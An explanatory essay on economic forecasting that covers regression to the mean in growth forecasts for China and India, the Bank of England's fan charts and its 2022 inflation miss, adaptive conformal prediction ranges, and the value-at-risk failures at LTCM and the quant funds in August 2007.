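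So far, growth in the second decade is also above the forecasts. China's total GDP grew by 5% in 2025, according to chinadata.live's *GDP Growth Rate*, and by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). China's population is changing very little, so growth per person is about the same. Growth per person would have to fall to about 2.6% a year from 2027 to bring the average for 2023–33 down to 3.3%. In October 2025, the IMF projected that total growth would slow to 3.4% by 2030, according to Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026).

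India is further from its forecast. Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026) reports growth of 7.9% for April to September 2026. That is about 7% per person, compared with a forecast of 3.9% for the decade. The IMF expects 7.0% for 2026 as a whole, according to IANS's *IMF raises India's growth forecast to 7 pc* (2026).

Pritchett and Summers also warned that rapid growth tends to end abruptly. Brazil's GDP per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. They listed 28 episodes in which growth had exceeded 6% a year for at least eight years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in a slowdown, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%. China's growth per person has instead slowed gradually, from 6.4% a year in 2013–18 to 5.0% in 2018–23.

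### Whether official forecasts allow enough for regression

Two countries are a small sample, especially when they attracted attention because their growth was so unusual. Pritchett and Summers therefore looked at the IMF's forecasts for 185 countries. If a country had grown 5 points faster than average over the previous decade, the IMF typically forecast that it would stay 2.4 points ahead over the next five years. In the past, such countries had stayed only 1.3 points ahead. However, the historical figure comes from a single pair of periods, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2.5 points, so the IMF could have allowed for the right amount of regression to the mean.

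They also point out that past growth explained 26% of the variation in the forecasts but only 4% of the variation in actual growth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasts leave out surprises. If a forecaster applied the regression rule perfectly, past growth would explain all of the variation in the forecasts.

Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, used much more data, covering 142 countries between 1950 and 2010. They estimated that each extra percentage point of growth in one decade predicts 0.31 points more growth in the next. In their example, a country with a growth rate of 6% should expect 3.1% in the next decade. They give a 95% probability that this country's growth will be between 2.7% and 3.5%, but that range is a confidence interval for the average of many such countries. With the standard deviation of 2 points that Pritchett and Summers give for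 growth rates, a prediction interval for one country would run from about −0.6% to 6.8%.

Ho and Mauro then examined the ten-year forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff had made to judge whether low-income countries could repay their debts. For a country with past growth of 2.4%, the typical forecast was 3.1%, while the regression rule gave 2.0%. They found that the OECD's forecasts and averages of private forecasts were similarly optimistic.

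Too little regression to the mean explains only a small part of this gap. The two forecasts follow these lines:

IMF and World Bank staff: forecast = 2.2 + 0.37 × past growth

regression rule: forecast = 1.26 + 0.31 × past growth

The multipliers are close, and most of the gap comes from the first number in each line. Staff were optimistic about nearly every country, including those that had hardly grown. Ho and Mauro warn against separating the two kinds of error too precisely, since many different teams made the forecasts and the lines look different in other data. But correcting only the multiplier here would remove about 0.14 of the 1.1 points.

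Small errors of this kind can add up to a lot of debt. Ho and Mauro imagine a government that expects its debt to stay at 50% of GDP for 20 years. Growth then turns out half a percentage point lower each year, so GDP falls short of the forecast by 0.5% in the first year, 1% in the second and 10% in the twentieth. If each 1% shortfall adds 0.4% of GDP to that year's borrowing, the extra borrowing comes to 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 42% of GDP, which takes debt above 90%.

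Ho and Mauro compared the IMF's shorter forecasts with actual growth and found that the average forecast was 0.06 points too high for the current year and 0.34 points too high three to five years ahead. Five years ahead, the median error was also 0.34 points, compared with −0.08 for the regression rule. This comparison favours the rule, because they estimated it from data that included most of the outcomes. It also measures only bias, not how far the forecasts missed for individual countries.

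Hellwig (2018), in *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts*, tested for regression to the mean more directly by checking how actual growth related to the IMF's forecasts. He found that the forecasts behaved like those of an overfitted model, one that follows its past data too closely. They gave too much weight to visible signs of success or failure and too little to growth's tendency to return to the average. Together with Ho and Mauro's results, this is good evidence that official forecasts have been too optimistic and have allowed too little for regression to the mean, though the IMF's record on India shows that adjusting a forecast toward the average can be wrong for a particular country.

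### Which average to use

The rule pulls every forecast towards an average, so the forecaster has to choose which countries and period to average. Ho and Mauro report that middle-income countries grew by 1.0% a year in the 1980s and 3.0% in the 2000s. The correlation with growth in the previous decade was 0.27 for the 1980s and 0.36 for the 2000s. For a middle-income country growing at 10%, the 1980s figures give a forecast of 3.4% and the 2000s figures give 5.5%.

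The same choice affects how we judge official forecasters. Low-income countries grew by 0.7% in the 1980s and 3.1% in the 2000s. The staff forecast of 3.1% assumes only that the typical country would match the latest decade's average, although it looks optimistic beside the record since 1950.

Pritchett and Summers also tested whether China and India are too big to compare with countries like Gabon and Jordan, which are both on the list of rapid-growth episodes. They let the multiplier vary with a country's size. When they left China and India out of the data, growth persisted less in large countries than in small ones, which lowered the two countries' forecasts to between about 3% and 4%. But no other country is nearly as populous, so the calculation extended the pattern far beyond the data. These forecasts also turned out to be less accurate than the original ones.

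They found more support for the idea that booms last longer than slumps. From 1980 on, countries with above-average growth kept an average of 0.44 of their lead, while those below average kept 0.07 of their deficit. Using 0.44 as the multiplier raises the forecast for the country growing at 10% from 4.4% to 5.5%.

Real differences between countries can also persist, and the rule allows for them only on average. If China had a lasting advantage over other fast growers, one decade of data could not distinguish it from luck, but two fast decades would be better evidence than one. A regression for the 2000s that used the previous two decades gave multipliers of 0.27 and 0.16. With these, a country 8 points above average in both decades would keep a lead of about 3.5 points, instead of the 2.6 points implied by the one-decade multiplier of 0.33. But in the same regression for the 1990s, the earlier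 decade added almost nothing.

Some countries grow steadily for a very long time. Denmark's output per person grew by 1.9% a year in the decades before the First World War, and extending that rate for 94 years predicts its level in 2010 to within about 1.3%. This is consistent with regression to the mean, because 1.9% is so close to the average that adjusting it toward the average would barely change it.

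Structural change is harder to handle, because it can alter both the average and the multiplier. In April 2024 the IMF described a downward trend in world growth that began in rich countries in the early 2000s and reached poorer ones after the financial crisis of 2008. More than half of the decline came from slower productivity growth. A forecaster who uses a long-run average assumes that this trend will reverse. The income term in Pritchett and Summers's forecasts carries the opposite risk, because it depends on a recent pattern continuing. For most of the period since 1960, poorer countries did not grow faster than rich ones, and the term was large only in recent data. It improved their forecasts because the new relationship continued.

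### Secrist's mistake

Fast-growing countries can slow down and slow-growing ones speed up without growth rates becoming more alike, because other countries may take their places at the top and bottom.

Horace Secrist made this mistake on a large scale in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933). He ranked businesses by their results in the first year of his data, divided them into groups and followed each group's average. The best groups got worse and the worst got better, and he concluded that businesses were converging on mediocrity.

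The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out the error in a review the same year. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, quotes his central point that the groups would have moved apart if Secrist had grouped the businesses by their results in the final year instead. To see why, suppose profit rates average 10% every year with a standard deviation of 5 points, follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next.

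| Firms grouped by | Gap between top and bottom fifths, year 1 | Same gap, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits in year 1 | 14 points | 7 points |
| Profits in year 2 | 7 points | 14 points |

The first row looks like convergence and the second like divergence, although they describe the same firms and the spread of profits has not changed. Hotelling's test for real convergence was whether the variation among individual firms was shrinking. He later wrote that the thesis of Secrist's book was "interesting but false" if read as a claim about business, and "true but trivial" if read as a description of regression to the mean.

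Nearly sixty years later, Milton Friedman, a former student of Hotelling's, found leading economists making the same mistake about countries. A book on productivity and a review of it had both used a chart of 16 industrial countries, in which those with the lowest output per hour in 1950 grew fastest up to 1979. Any country whose 1950 figure was unusually low, through bad luck or bad measurement, would appear to grow fast. When Friedman plotted growth against output per hour in 1979 instead, the pattern almost vanished except in Japan and the United States.

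Friedman thought the countries really had converged, because another chart in the book showed the variation among them shrinking, which is Hotelling's test for convergence. That test can mislead if early figures contain more measurement error than later ones, because better record-keeping alone will then make countries look more alike. Friedman suspected that the regression fallacy was "the most common fallacy in the statistical analysis of economic data".

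Even economists writing about regression to the mean can mistake it for the effect of something else. Pritchett and Summers argue that a move to democracy could slow China's growth, citing 22 cases in which a country was growing by more than 2% a year before such a move. Growth fell in all but one, from an average of 4.8% a year to 1.3%. But they selected these cases for their fast growth. If growth averages 2% across countries and has a correlation of 0.3 from one period to the next, it should have fallen to 2.8% with no change of government, which accounts for 2.0 points of the 3.5-point fall. To measure the effect of democracy, they would have to compare these countries with others that had grown just as fast and kept the same political system.

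## Inflation forecasts at the Bank of England: do the intervals hold?

A prediction interval for one country's growth can be so wide that a forecaster may prefer to publish only the central figure. In February 1996, the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show a range of outcomes and the probability of each part of that range. Outsiders could then check how often inflation fell within the published ranges.

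The Bank needs forecasts because changes in interest rates take time to affect prices. Its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has set interest rates since 1997. The MPC's current target is 2% inflation, and its quarterly forecasts now reach three years ahead.

### Drawing the fan

The Bank's earlier charts showed a single line for inflation, with a shaded band extending above and below it by the average past error. Many readers took the band's edges as limits, although inflation could be expected to fall outside them almost half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley explain in *The Inflation Report projections* how the Bank built the charts that replaced these.

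The forecasters start with a central path, the most likely value of inflation at each date. They base the spread around this path on the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the MPC can widen or narrow the spread. The MPC also judges whether inflation is more likely to end up on one side of the path than the other. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and gave their customers windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend little of this money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to exceed its estimate than to fall short of it.

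To put a number on such a judgement, staff run a model with the alternative assumption. Suppose the central path is 2%, the alternative would add 2 points to inflation, and the MPC gives it a weight of 20%. The average forecast then rises by 0.4 points to 2.4%, while the most likely value stays at 2%. The Bank represents this with half of one bell curve joined to half of a wider one. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the lower and upper halves, then:

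average − most likely value = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Since √(2/π) is about 0.8, a difference of 0.4 requires σ₂ to be 0.5 points larger than σ₁. If σ₂ is 1.5 and σ₁ is 1, inflation has a 60% chance of being above 2%.

The darkest band on the chart is the narrowest one that contains 10% of the probability. The Bank then adds pairs of lighter bands, each pair containing another 10%, until the fan covers 90%. In this example the darkest band runs from 1.9% to 2.2% and the whole fan from 0.4% to 4.5%. Inflation has a 6% chance of being above the fan and a 4% chance of being below it.

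Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected that the most likely value understates average inflation when the risks are mainly upward. The most likely value is the best central figure only if all misses are equally bad, whatever their size. He proposed bands that inflation is equally likely to fall above or below. The 90% band in the example would then run from 0.5% to 4.6%.

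### Counting the misses

If 40 independent forecasts each have a correct 90% band, about four outcomes should fall outside. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k misses in n forecasts:

n! / (k!(n − k)!) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If the bands were the right width, eight or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time, and no misses 1.5% of the time. Eight or more would therefore suggest that the bands are too narrow, and none would suggest that they are too wide.

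The Bank's forecasts overlap, so they are not independent. Each quarterly forecast of inflation over the next year shares three of its four quarters with the previous one, so one jump in petrol prices can cause four misses in a row. If misses always came in fours, 40 forecasts would provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and a miss rate of 20% or more would occur by chance 26% of the time. To correct for this, a tester can use only every fourth forecast, or allow for the correlation when calculating how many misses chance could produce.

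The intervals are harder to test two years ahead. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues ran a range of formal and informal tests in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), but the latest two-year forecast with a known outcome dated from May 2003. The MPC had made 24 quarterly forecasts by then, covering only about three separate two-year periods. If a forecast shows inflation missing the target in two years, the MPC can also change interest rates to prevent it, which complicates the test. Forecasts one year ahead are easier to judge because inflation responds slowly to interest rates.

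In the early years, the one-year bands were too wide. The central forecasts were unbiased, but inflation stayed closer to them than the charts implied. The first charts used forecast errors going back to the mid-1980s, and inflation had since become much more stable.

A later comparison, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025), found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated and the growth charts less so. But a forecast band can have good average coverage and still fail for long stretches. A 90% band that misses eight of 80 outcomes has exactly the right coverage, even if all eight misses come in the same two years.

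### Inflation at 11%

UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), this was more than 8 points above the mid-2021 forecasts and far outside the widest band. In the example above, the 90% band extends 2.5 points above the central path. For it to extend 8 points, σ₂ would have to be nearly 5 points instead of 1.5.

The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's record with those of other forecasters. The table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, for forecasts of inflation one year ahead, in percentage points.

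| Period | Bank of England | Outside forecasters of UK inflation | European Central Bank | Bank of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| January 2020 to March 2021 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| April 2021 to September 2023 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.99 | 3.07 |

The Bank's errors had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the outside forecasters. Averaging the two sets of forecasts would have reduced the typical error by less than 1%, because both missed the same events.

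*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common benchmarks. In the Bank's own evaluation, a simple model that used only past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead. COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, did about as well without any human judgement as the published forecasts. However, the Bank tested a version whose treatment of energy staff had improved after seeing what went wrong.

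A forecaster can be as accurate as its peers and still publish unreliable ranges. The typical one-year error rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. A 90% band based only on the first period would extend about 1 point either side of the forecast. If the later errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, that band would contain 21% of the later outcomes. The Bank's actual bands, which used errors going back to 2004, were wider but still much too narrow for the errors that followed.

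### What the forecasts assumed

The MPC's central forecast is conditional. It shows what should happen if oil and gas prices follow futures prices, interest rates follow the path that financial markets imply, and the government does what it has announced. The MPC may not believe all of these assumptions.

UK gas prices rose by 520% between the start of 2021 and August 2022. If gas and electricity make up 4% of household spending, doubling their prices adds 4 percentage points to inflation, even if no other price changes. Forecast bands based on past errors allow for wrong assumptions about energy prices, because earlier forecasts made them too, but only for errors as large as those in the record.

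To measure the effect of energy prices, the Bank of England put the actual prices into the models behind its August 2021 forecast. Energy prices explained about half of the peak error. Other global causes, such as supply-chain bottlenecks that raised the prices of imported goods, explained most of the rest. In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, uses this result to argue that the Bank would have predicted much of the inflation if it had known energy prices in advance.

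This is good evidence that energy was the largest missing input, but weaker evidence that the models were sound. Running the 2021 models on actual import prices left part of the error unexplained, and staff attributed more of it to import prices only after studying which goods had become more expensive. Energy also cannot fully explain why inflation fell more slowly after 2022 than the Bank repeatedly forecast. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank had relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation. COMPASS assumed that long-run expectations stayed at 2%, and Bernanke notes that its forecasts tended to return inflation to target too quickly.

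Assumptions about policy make the forecasts harder to interpret. Suppose the Bank forecasts 4% inflation in two years if interest rates follow the market path. The MPC then raises rates above that path, and inflation turns out to be 2%. The forecast may still have been correct, because it assumed that rates would follow the market path.

Forecasts can also mislead when their assumptions are implausible. In August 2022, the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would not help households with energy bills, although most people expected it to. In November 2022, it again forecast a long recession, largely because it assumed the interest rates implied by markets, which were probably higher than the MPC expected. That recession did not happen. Taylor would replace the market path for interest rates with one from a model, as Sweden's central bank does, because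 market rates have predicted actual rates very poorly for at least 20 years.

### The Lucas critique

Changing a policy can also change the relationships in past data that a model is based on. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique.

For example, suppose inflation each year equals the rate people expected plus a random surprise. While people trust the central bank, they always expect 2%. A surprise of 6 points raises inflation to 8%, and the next year it returns to 2%. A model fitted to data from this period will forecast 2% even after a large surprise, so the bank may decide it can safely ignore surprises. But once people notice that the bank no longer responds, they may start to expect half of last year's excess over 2% to continue. After the next 6-point surprise, inflation goes from 8% to 5% and then 3.5%, while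 the model still forecasts 2%. More data from the years when people trusted the bank would not improve the forecast.

Economists responded by building models that derive people's reactions to a new policy from the aims of households and firms. COMPASS is one of these models, but it fixed long-run inflation expectations at 2%, which ruled out the kind of change described in the example. Bernanke recommended modelling expectations from evidence instead of assuming that they always stay near the target.

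The critique matters more for some policies than for others. A routine quarter-point change in interest rates is unlikely to alter how people form expectations, while abandoning an inflation target probably would. The Bank of England thinks that disinflation after 2022 was slow partly because workers won higher pay to make up for higher prices, and that there may also have been lasting changes in how firms set prices and wages. The slow disinflation therefore doesn't prove that a loss of trust was to blame.

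### The Bernanke review and what followed

Bernanke's review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasting record was about average among central banks. Its most serious criticism was of the Bank's outdated software and poorly maintained models. It also recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts.

Bernanke accepted past errors as a reasonable starting point for the width of a fan, but he objected that the MPC then adjusted the width and skew with little or no quantitative basis, which gave "a false sense of precision". The MPC also adjusted the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment without systematically allowing for the links between them, although a shock that raises inflation often raises unemployment too. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little. He recommended publishing the record of past errors,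 a description of the main risks, and scenarios that show what would happen under different assumptions.

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Ben Bernanke's recommendations, and *Managing the present, shaping the future* (Lombardelli, 2024) set out a plan that November. Under the new approach, the central forecast became a "reasonable baseline" that a majority of the Monetary Policy Committee accepts, instead of the committee's best collective judgement. In January 2026 the Bank published its first annual-style evaluation of its forecasts, along with the code.

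A new energy shock soon tested the approach. In February 2026, the Bank forecast that inflation would be 2.0% in April. After conflict in the Middle East raised energy prices, the actual figure was 2.8%. The Bank's April report contained three scenarios and no central forecast, which had last happened in May 2020. The scenarios, A, B and C, varied both energy prices and second-round effects, meaning further rises in wages and other prices. Taylor discussed two more, T and M:

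| Energy prices | Weak second-round effects | Central judgement | Strong second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow futures prices | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise sharply | | | C |

The Bank's three scenarios changed both assumptions at once, so readers could not tell how much each mattered. Taylor plotted all nine combinations and found that second-round effects made little difference in the first year and much more in the second and third.

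By September inflation was 3.5%. In its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), the Bank of England forecast that it would reach about 5% by the middle of 2027, and the MPC raised interest rates to 4%. The report's opening summary gives only that figure for the peak, without a probability range.

### Probabilities or scenarios

Numerical probabilities help people make decisions. Suppose a firm would lose £10 million if inflation passed 5%, and can insure against this loss for £1 million. On average, the insurance saves money if the chance of the loss is above 10%. If the firm has only a scenario in which inflation reaches 6%, with no probability attached, it cannot work out whether the insurance is worth buying.

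Probabilities also make a forecaster accountable. If inflation falls outside 90% bands in half of all quarters, the bands are wrong. A scenario without a probability cannot be checked this way, because it does not specify how often it should come true. Without stated probabilities, readers may also supply their own, for instance by assuming that the middle of three scenarios is the most likely. Taylor defends the fan chart by arguing that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", meaning that hiding uncertainty does not remove it.

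Scenarios explain causes better than fan charts do. Inflation of 5% calls for one policy if it comes from a brief rise in gas prices and another if wages and prices are pushing each other up, but a fan chart shows the same 5% in both cases. Scenarios can also show how the MPC would respond, and they keep inflation, growth and unemployment consistent with one another. They are most useful when something has happened that the record of past errors doesn't cover. But the economist Tomasz Wieladek warned, in a response collected in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*, that guidance based on scenarios might raise the extra return investors demand for holding UK assets.

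The Bank could publish both scenarios and probabilities. Staff set the energy prices in scenario C at about the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options prices, which gave part of that scenario a rough probability. Taylor suggests giving the public such guidance for scenarios generally.

Better statistical methods could also address some of Bernanke's objections. Aikman and colleagues used quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of future inflation from current conditions. One equation might estimate the level inflation has a 5% chance of exceeding, and another the level it has a 5% chance of falling below. The width and skew of the range then come from data instead of a committee's judgement. These forecasts did better than the fan charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes, but they still depend on past data.

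### How sure individual experts are

If a central bank publishes no probabilities, people have to rely on their own judgement or that of experts. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore tested experts' judgements in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024). The survey, which began in 1968, asks economists to divide 100% among ranges for US growth, inflation and other figures. On average the economists had 53% confidence in their forecasts, but they were right only 23% of the time.

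One surprise can make dozens of economists wrong at once, so thousands of answers amount to far fewer independent tests. Even so, a gap of 30 points over many years is strong evidence that individual experts' ranges are too narrow. The ranges in the Bank's early charts were too wide, perhaps because the Bank started from past errors rather than from how confident anyone felt.

Combining experts' ranges helps when the experts disagree. If one economist is sure that inflation will be between 1% and 3%, and another that it will be between 3% and 5%, their combined range runs from 1% to 5%. Combining ranges would have helped little in 2021, because outside forecasters made almost the same errors as the Bank.

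### Ranges that adjust to recent errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other computer scientists developed from the 1990s, sets the width of a range from past errors without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. In a simple version, the forecaster takes the last 19 errors, ignores their signs, and sets the range as the new forecast plus or minus the largest. If the order of the errors carries no information, the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20, by the same ranking argument as for weather ensembles. The range therefore has a 95% chance of containing the outcome.

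More generally, with n past errors ranked from smallest to largest, a range that should miss with probability α uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a 90% range based on 39 errors, that is the 36th. The guarantee holds for any forecasting method and for fat-tailed errors, though a bad method produces wide ranges.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the errors, including the new one, is equally likely. Inflation errors are not exchangeable, because they overlap and large ones cluster. The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions. A range that contains the outcome 99% of the time in calm periods and 60% in turbulent ones has 95% coverage overall if a tenth of periods are turbulent. With errors like those of 2015–19, the largest of 19 would typically be about 1.3 points, so a conformal range would also have failed in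 2022.

Adaptive versions change the width after each result. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021):

new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers α by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises α by 0.5 points, so nine hits cancel one miss, which is the right ratio for a 90% range.

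With this rule, the long-run miss rate must approach 10% even if structural change makes the old errors irrelevant. If α starts at the target, the gap between the miss rate and 10% after T forecasts is at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). After 1,000 forecasts, the gap cannot exceed 1.9 percentage points, but after ten years of quarterly forecasts it could still be as large as 47.5 points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would take 95 years of quarterly forecasts.

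The rule can also meet its guarantee with ranges that give no information. Three misses in a row reduce α from 10% to −3.5%, and the range then has to include every possible value for at least the next seven forecasts. A larger γ makes the ranges respond faster but also swing more widely.

A forecaster who issues a one-year inflation range must wait a year to learn whether it missed, so an adaptive range adjusts late. In mid-2021, the Bank's latest one-year errors were typically about 1 percentage point. An adaptive range issued then would still have been far too narrow for late 2022, and the ranges issued in 2023 would have been very wide, when inflation was already falling.

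## Long-Term Capital Management and the quant funds of August 2007

Hedge funds are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, and they can borrow as much as lenders will allow. By the late 1990s, many of them and their lenders used forecast ranges calculated from past prices to judge how much borrowing was safe. If those ranges are too narrow, a fund that relies on them can lose all its capital. In 1998 and again in 2007, some funds lost several times what the ranges implied, partly because of an unobserved variable, the positions of other funds.

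### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. It is the lower end of a prediction interval for the day's result. If results follow a bell curve with an average near zero, the 1% VaR is 2.33 times the standard deviation.

Suppose a fund has ten trades, and each gains or loses money with a standard deviation of $1 million a day. If ρ is the average correlation between two trades, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio, in millions of dollars, is:

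√(10 + 90ρ)

The last column of the table shows how much capital the fund needs to keep its VaR at or below 5% of that capital.

| Average correlation | Standard deviation | 1% VaR | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.2 million | $7.4 million | $147 million |
| 0.1 | $4.4 million | $10.1 million | $203 million |
| 0.5 | $7.4 million | $17.3 million | $345 million |
| 1 | $10.0 million | $23.3 million | $465 million |

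A manager who finds no correlation in past prices will think $147 million is enough. If the correlation then rises to 0.5, the fund will lose more than $7.4 million on about one day in six instead of one in a hundred, although no single trade has become riskier.

*Risk Management for Alternative Investments* (Jorion, 2018) describes two other ways to calculate VaR. In historical simulation, the manager applies the price changes of, say, the last 1,000 days to today's portfolio and takes the tenth-worst result. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer generates thousands of imaginary days from a statistical model. Historical simulation doesn't assume that price changes follow a bell curve, but it cannot produce a day worse than the worst on record, whereas Monte Carlo simulation can if its model allows for one.

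### How LTCM made money

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) opened in 1994. Its partners included a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve and two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It looked for pairs of investments whose prices had moved unusually far apart, bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of buying an older two-year US government bond and selling short a newly issued one. The two are almost identical, but investors pay slightly more for the new one because it is easier to trade.

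If two bonds will pay the same amount on the same date, and one costs $98.00 and the other $98.20, a fund that buys the first and shorts the second will eventually earn 20 cents. This is only 0.2%, but a fund that buys $25 of such bonds for each $1 of its own capital earns 5%. If the gap first widens to 60 cents, however, the fund loses 10% of its capital, even though the trade will still make money for anyone who can hold it until the bonds mature.

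LTCM returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and 17% in 1997, after fees. At the end of 1997, it gave $2.7 billion back to investors without reducing its positions, which left it with about $4.7 billion of capital and assets worth 28 times as much. Some Wall Street firms had similar ratios, including Goldman Sachs at 34, but regulators said such firms held less volatile assets, and they also had other sources of income.

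LTCM maintained that its fund was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the US stock market. Rahl reports in *Value-at-Risk* that it told investors to expect a standard deviation of $45 million a day. If daily returns are independent, that is $714 million a year, or 15% of the fund's capital, which is typical of the stock market. The corresponding daily 1% VaR was about $105 million.

### August and September 1998

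LTCM's first trouble came in July 1998, when the investment bank Salomon, where several LTCM partners had once worked, closed its own similar bond-trading unit and began selling some of its positions. According to GAO, the sales widened the gaps between certain prices, which hurt LTCM.

On 17 August 1998, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere sold risky or hard-to-trade assets and bought the safest government bonds. LTCM had bet on the opposite in many markets at once. On 21 August it lost $550 million, about 12 times the daily standard deviation of $45 million it had given investors. If that figure had been right and results had followed a bell curve, a loss that large would be expected about once in 10³¹ years. LTCM lost $1.8 billion over the whole of August, nearly nine times the monthly standard deviation of $206 million implied by the daily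 figure. It lost another $500 million on a single day in September.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) gives three reasons why the models failed. Prices moved much further than in the calmer years that supplied the data. Markets that had seemed unrelated fell together, because LTCM had spread the same kind of bet around the world. Trading also dried up, so LTCM could not cut its positions without losing more. In *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (2000), Jorion similarly blames reliance on recent history and concentrated risk.

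The third problem made the others worse. At the end of August, LTCM had over $125 billion of assets and only $2.3 billion of capital, a ratio of about 54. To bring the ratio back to 28, it would have had to sell about $60 billion of assets. Losing only 0.5% on those sales would have cost it another $300 million, or 13% of its remaining capital. Some of its futures positions made up more than a tenth of all outstanding contracts, and a fund cannot learn from its own price record what will happen when it sells on that scale for the first time.

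### The rescue

On 20 September, officials from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Treasury visited LTCM's offices. William McDonough, the New York Fed's president, later told Congress that they found its positions were much larger than other firms had imagined (*Statement by William J. McDonough*, 1998). LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose $3–5 billion if it failed, which would not have bankrupted them. McDonough was more worried that dozens of firms would sell the same assets at once, and that some markets might stop functioning for days.

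The New York Fed brought together Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan on 22 September, and the Swiss bank UBS joined them. Two teams studied whether the banks could take over LTCM's positions and decided they could not. On the morning of 23 September an outside group offered to buy the portfolio, but the offer expired at 12.30 pm without a deal. By that evening, 14 banks and securities firms had agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. McDonough testified that no public money was involved and that the Fed had pressured nobody. The partners' stake fell from $1.6 billion at the start of the year to $30 million by November.

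LTCM had more than 75 trading partners, and each saw mainly its own dealings with the fund. Most held collateral against what LTCM owed them that day, so they thought they were safe. The Fed had surveyed banks about hedge funds the previous winter and found no cause for concern. In March the futures regulator received a report that showed LTCM's borrowing and its large derivatives positions, but considered only whether these threatened the markets it supervised. Days before the rescue, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan told Congress that hedge funds were "strongly regulated by those who lend the money". GAO thinks regulators might have missed the danger even if they had shared everything they knew, because they looked at debts after subtracting collateral.

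### Four days in August 2007

Nine years later, funds that chose shares by computer had a similar crisis. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful of them reported record losses. Their portfolios were secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted those that had done better:

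weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

The strategy profits when yesterday's moves partly reverse. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as competition grew. A fund could keep its returns up only by borrowing more, so Khandani and Lo also calculated the results for a fund that bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short for each $1 of capital.

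| Date | Return with $1 bought and $1 shorted | Return with $4 bought and $4 shorted |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006, so the losses on Wednesday and Thursday were each more than five standard deviations. The overall US stock market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. A fund with the higher borrowing lost 25% if it sold on Thursday night, but only 7% over the four days if it kept its positions until Friday night.

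Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large funds of this type had sold off their portfolios quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded money. To close its positions, such a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has shorted. This moves prices against every other fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then have to close theirs too.

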